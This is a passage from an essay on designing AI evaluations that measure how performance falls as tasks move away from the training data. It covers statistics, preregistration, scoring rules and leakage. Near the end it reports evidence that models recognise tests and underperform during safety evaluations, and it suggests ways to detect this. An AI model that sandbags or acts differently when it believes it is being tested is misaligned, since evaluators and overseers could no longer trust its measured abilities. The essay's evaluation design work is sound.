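The most convincing measure is for a cooperating developer to remove a subject from the training data. Luo and colleagues did this by date, training a model with 7 billion parameters only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Later information was hard to keep out. They note that Talkie, an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identifies the US president of 1936. Scanned books carry modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' credits. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern ideas, because modern people or models usually write the examples. The researchers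 therefore accepted an example answer only if its words came from an old source text, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

*Introducing talkie* describes testing models on Python, a programming language created decades after their training data ends, with a few example functions in the prompt. In one case, the model saw a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote one that shifts it back. The model mainly had to change a plus to a minus, but few tests of a modern model could use a task so far from its training data.

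Excluding text from training gives misleading results when it makes a model weaker overall. Luo and colleagues' model got 43% on a set of easy science questions, against 77% for a smaller modern model. If Luo and colleagues' model failed at something invented after 1913, the cause could be general weakness rather than the missing text. Comparing it with a second model that had the same amount of text removed at random, as in the cyclone experiment, would separate the two causes. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated a language model with a true hold-out, meaning a strict separation of training and test data verified on open data.

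The towns have no such developer, so they define the bands by how the codes were made and register embedding distance as a second measure. If the curve looks much the same on both measures, a quirk of either one is less likely to explain it.

### How many tasks

If a model succeeds on 60% of the 200 tasks in a band, and the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

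or about 7 percentage points. But the tasks aren't independent. A model that misreads one hospital plan will probably misread others, so 20 hospital applications provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. If the correlation between tasks of the same kind is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

and the margin by the square root of that, to about 12 points. The 200 tasks are then worth 69 independent ones. Because there are only ten kinds of project, a stricter calculation gives 13.

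A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3 on three benchmarks. If the groups were of equal size, those figures would imply correlations of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Miller's groups consist of questions about one passage or translations of one question, so their questions are more closely related than those about one kind of building project. At a correlation of 0.3, the towns' margin would be 18 points.

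Adding new kinds of project helps more than adding more tasks of the same kinds, as these margins for one band show (again at 60% success and a correlation of 0.1).

| Tasks | Kinds of project | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 12 points |
| 400 | 10 | 11 points |
| 200 | 20 | 9 points |
| 200 | 40 | 8 points |

Using the same ten kinds of project in every band, rather than different kinds in each, would also reduce the margin of error on the difference between two bands from about 16 points to about 9, because the differences between kinds cancel out. This assumes that a kind of project that is hard in one band is equally hard in the other.

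These formulas assume large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. First Proof had only ten. Nature describes it as the first project to combine research-level mathematics, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The best of the four AI systems tested got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The exact 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from 35% to 93%. First Proof was a good test of those ten problems, but ten are too few to show the shape of a decline in performance.

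### Registering the plan

Preregistration means committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, usually in a public registry. It became common in psychology after a large 2015 project repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites these figures and notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

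Experiments on AI models need the same protection because researchers can so easily try again with a different prompt. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a study of whether models' answers drift towards a number mentioned earlier, as people's do. The versions differed in such things as the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. An ordinary benchmark leaves researchers fewer of these choices because its questions and scoring are fixed, but the towns have a great many because they are designing everything themselves.

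The researchers' plan should give the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, and how they will handle refusals and broken files. Vaccaro's template also calls for the number of prompts tried in pilots, which matters because the best of fifteen prompts may have scored highest partly by luck.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) registers a study for a model that does not exist yet. The researcher lists which future models are eligible and runs the study on the first one released, so nobody can tune the prompt to that model before registering the study.

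To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). They tried 11 set-ups on each model and noted which produced a false finding. In about 73% of the cases where a set-up produced one, it did not do so on the next model. They registered their study on 25 March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not on the first eligible new model.

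If the towns wait for the next model, a forecast has to cover both how strong that model is and how well it generalises. To solve this, they could run a pilot on separate band 1 applications after the release, and have the forecasts state how far the score will fall from the pilot score.

The towns may also want to improve their forecasting formula along the way. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that fixing the type of statistical model too early can be needlessly restrictive. It proposes a two-part registration, and researchers complete the first part before training anything. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a staged protocol for AI evaluation, also allows goals to change and uses registration to make the changes visible.

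### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the model scores 80% in the pilot, so both forecasts start there. The gradual forecast for the five bands is 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The threshold forecast is 80%, 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%.

The towns need a rule that rewards honest forecasts. Chan points out that a regulator that punished underestimates more heavily than overestimates would encourage forecasters to overestimate. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains that a scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their average score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened is not proper. Someone who believes the chance of success is 70% would expect to average 0.58 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 by reporting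 100%.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. It is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects to average −0.61 by forecasting 70% and −0.76 by forecasting 90%. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity, so the plan should limit forecasts to between 1% and 99%.

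In the made-up results, the model succeeds on 90 of the 200 tasks in band 4 and fails on 110. The two forecasts for that band score

gradual: 90 × ln 0.5 + 110 × ln 0.5 = −138.6

threshold: 90 × ln 0.2 + 110 × ln 0.8 = −144.8 − 24.5 = −169.4

after rounding. The table gives the same calculation for every band.

| Band | Successes out of 200 | Gradual forecast | Its score | Threshold forecast | Its score |
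| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 160 (80%) | 80% | −100.1 | 80% | −100.1 |
| 2 | 142 (71%) | 70% | −120.5 | 80% | −125.0 |
| 3 | 130 (65%) | 60% | −130.5 | 80% | −141.7 |
| 4 | 90 (45%) | 50% | −138.6 | 20% | −169.4 |
| 5 | 60 (30%) | 40% | −126.5 | 20% | −127.8 |
| Total | 582 | | −616.2 | | −664.0 |

The gradual forecast scored 47.8 higher than the threshold forecast. Predicting 60% for every task would have scored −680.3, and predicting the exact success rate in each band would have scored −609.8. The threshold forecast was therefore better than ignoring distance, and the gradual forecast was close to the best possible.

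Nearly two-thirds of the lead comes from band 4. The threshold forecast would have won that band if the model had scored below 34%, which is just inside the 12-point margin. It would still have lost overall, but either forecast could have won a test with only bands 1, 4 and 5.

Taken literally, a lead of 47.8 means that the results were more than 10²⁰ times as probable under the gradual forecast as under the threshold forecast. Dividing the lead by 2.9, to allow roughly for related tasks, reduces this ratio to about 14 million. Even that greatly overstates the evidence for gradual decline in general, because the ratio compares two exact lists of percentages. A threshold forecaster who had said 70% and 35% instead of 80% and 20% would have done much better.

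Which forecast won may not matter to the town with the most at stake. Nguyen and Fithian use scores that each depend on a single decision, and note that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of such scores. Suppose a town would use the model only where its chance of success exceeds 90%. The matching score gives a penalty of 0.9 whenever the forecast is above 90% and the model fails, and 0.1 whenever the forecast is below 90% and the model succeeds. Both forecasts stay below 90% throughout, so they tie, and the town would have decided against using the model with either one.

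### Trying the method on older models

Before relying on a forecasting method, forecasters can backtest it by applying it to past data as if the later results were unknown. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, sorted 38 older models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

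The most accurate of six methods predicted a model's general score from its release date, then used that score to predict its result on each benchmark. Its typical error for the best models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting benchmark results directly from the release date and about 20 for the worst method.

They then used the second-best method, for which more data were available, to forecast scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. The forecast was 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available ones. This difference of 33 points is about three and a half times the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. The researchers also warned that their method ignored the recent practice of letting models reason for longer. That practice was too new for the backtest to measure its effect.

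The towns could run several older models on a separate practice set of applications, fit a curve to the results for bands 1 to 3 and see how well it predicts those for bands 4 and 5. They should limit how many kinds of curve they try, because if they try enough, one will fit the past results by luck. Finance researchers study this problem as backtest overfitting, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites several works on it.

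Hindsight is a subtler danger, especially when the forecaster is a language model. Shan and colleagues asked models to estimate how well named AI systems would do on benchmarks. On seven benchmarks that predated Claude's training cutoff, its estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight released after the cutoff, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than ranking by release date did, a difference within the margin of error. An older model, GPT-4.1, beat ranking by release date by 21 points for systems from before its cutoff but did 4 points worse for later ones. A method that used no language model also ranked newer systems less accurately, so hindsight probably explains only part of the drop.

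A hidden test avoids much of this problem. Shan and colleagues also entered a competition in which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, programs predict AI systems' answers to questions from benchmarks in a private pool. Over 39 trial cases, their average squared error before seeing any answers was 0.199, a real but modest improvement on the 0.250 from always saying 50%. In their tests on public benchmarks, an estimate made without seeing any answers was about as accurate as one based on four to eight graded answers from the system itself, so the towns would learn more from a small pilot than from a model's reputation.

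### What the results should change

The forecast of a gradual decline was the most accurate, but that doesn't show broad skill, since local skill can also produce a gradual decline. The human results matter more here, because the towns chose tasks on which officers score about 80% in every band, while the model's score fell from 80% to 30%. Suppose an analyst had registered these probabilities for the fall between band 1 and band 5.

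| Fall | If skill is broad | If skill is local | Probability of broad skill afterwards, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 points | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% |
| 10 to 30 points | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Over 30 points | 0.15 | 0.60 | 20% |

The model's score fell by 50 points, so the analyst should lower the probability that the model has broad skill to 20%, even though the predicted sudden collapse did not happen.

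Confidence in broad skill should fall further if the drop remains under partial credit and with an equal number of steps in each band, and if it appears in most of the ten kinds of project. It should also fall if, within a band, the model fails mainly on the tasks furthest from familiar text by embedding distance.

If the model stays near 80% in bands 4 and 5, that is evidence against local skill, especially if the developer can confirm that it never practised on invented codes. Errors on the tasks that people find hard, whatever their distance from the training data, would also be evidence against it. A model that starts badly in band 5 but reaches 80% after an officer corrects its first twenty reports has learned during the task.

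A high score in band 1 should do little to favour either hypothesis, because both predict it. Results from one kind of project also support only limited conclusions, since every model tested by Boglioni and colleagues did badly on at least one shifted test, however well it did on others.

### Leaks, practice, recognition and cost

Private tasks stay private only until the first test, so the towns should treat used tasks as public. They could divide the 1,000 applications into five batches and use a new batch for each model, but with 40 tasks in each band the margin would grow from 12 to 17 points. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshing a benchmark or drawing its tasks at random from a growing pool. The towns could also put a few used tasks into each later test. If a new model does much better on those than on fresh tasks from the same band, the used tasks have probably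 leaked.

According to shash42, developers can now create training data for a type of task from a description alone, and even regularly updated benchmarks are easy to train for unless their content drifts unpredictably. Publicly pre-registering a test therefore helps developers train for it. If the plan is to test models on invented building codes, developers can read it and create similar tasks. Registering a test for the next model makes this problem worse because it gives them months to do so.

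One option is to publish only a cryptographic hash of the test plan, a short code computed from the full text that doesn't reveal it. After the test, readers can compute the code again from the released plan and confirm that nothing has changed. Forecasters still need some information, so they could receive a description with the identifying details removed, as in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), if they agree not to share it.

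A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report points to evidence of models underperforming during safety tests. If a model did this only when an application looked artificial, its score would drop in bands 4 and 5, which would look like a failure to generalise. The towns can reduce the risk by using the same forms, file types and small mistakes in every band, and by mixing test applications with real ones. They could also ask officers to guess which applications are artificial, because if officers can tell, a model may be able to as well.

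Finally, people have to mark the reports. Two officers who each spend 20 minutes on every report would need about 667 hours in total for 1,000 reports. A program could check the fields that have definite answers, while the officers mark a random 200 reports in full, which would take about 133 hours. Marking with a language model would take less of the officers' time, but its biases could differ between familiar and invented codes, so the officers' sample should cover every band. Vaccaro would also have the plan specify the marker's version and prompt.

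More open-ended tasks take far more effort to mark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* relied on researchers with unpublished papers to do the marking, partly because ordinary peer reviewers are overstretched and inconsistent. A test with two papers instead of 200 tasks per band can show in detail how a model fails, but it can't produce a degradation curve.
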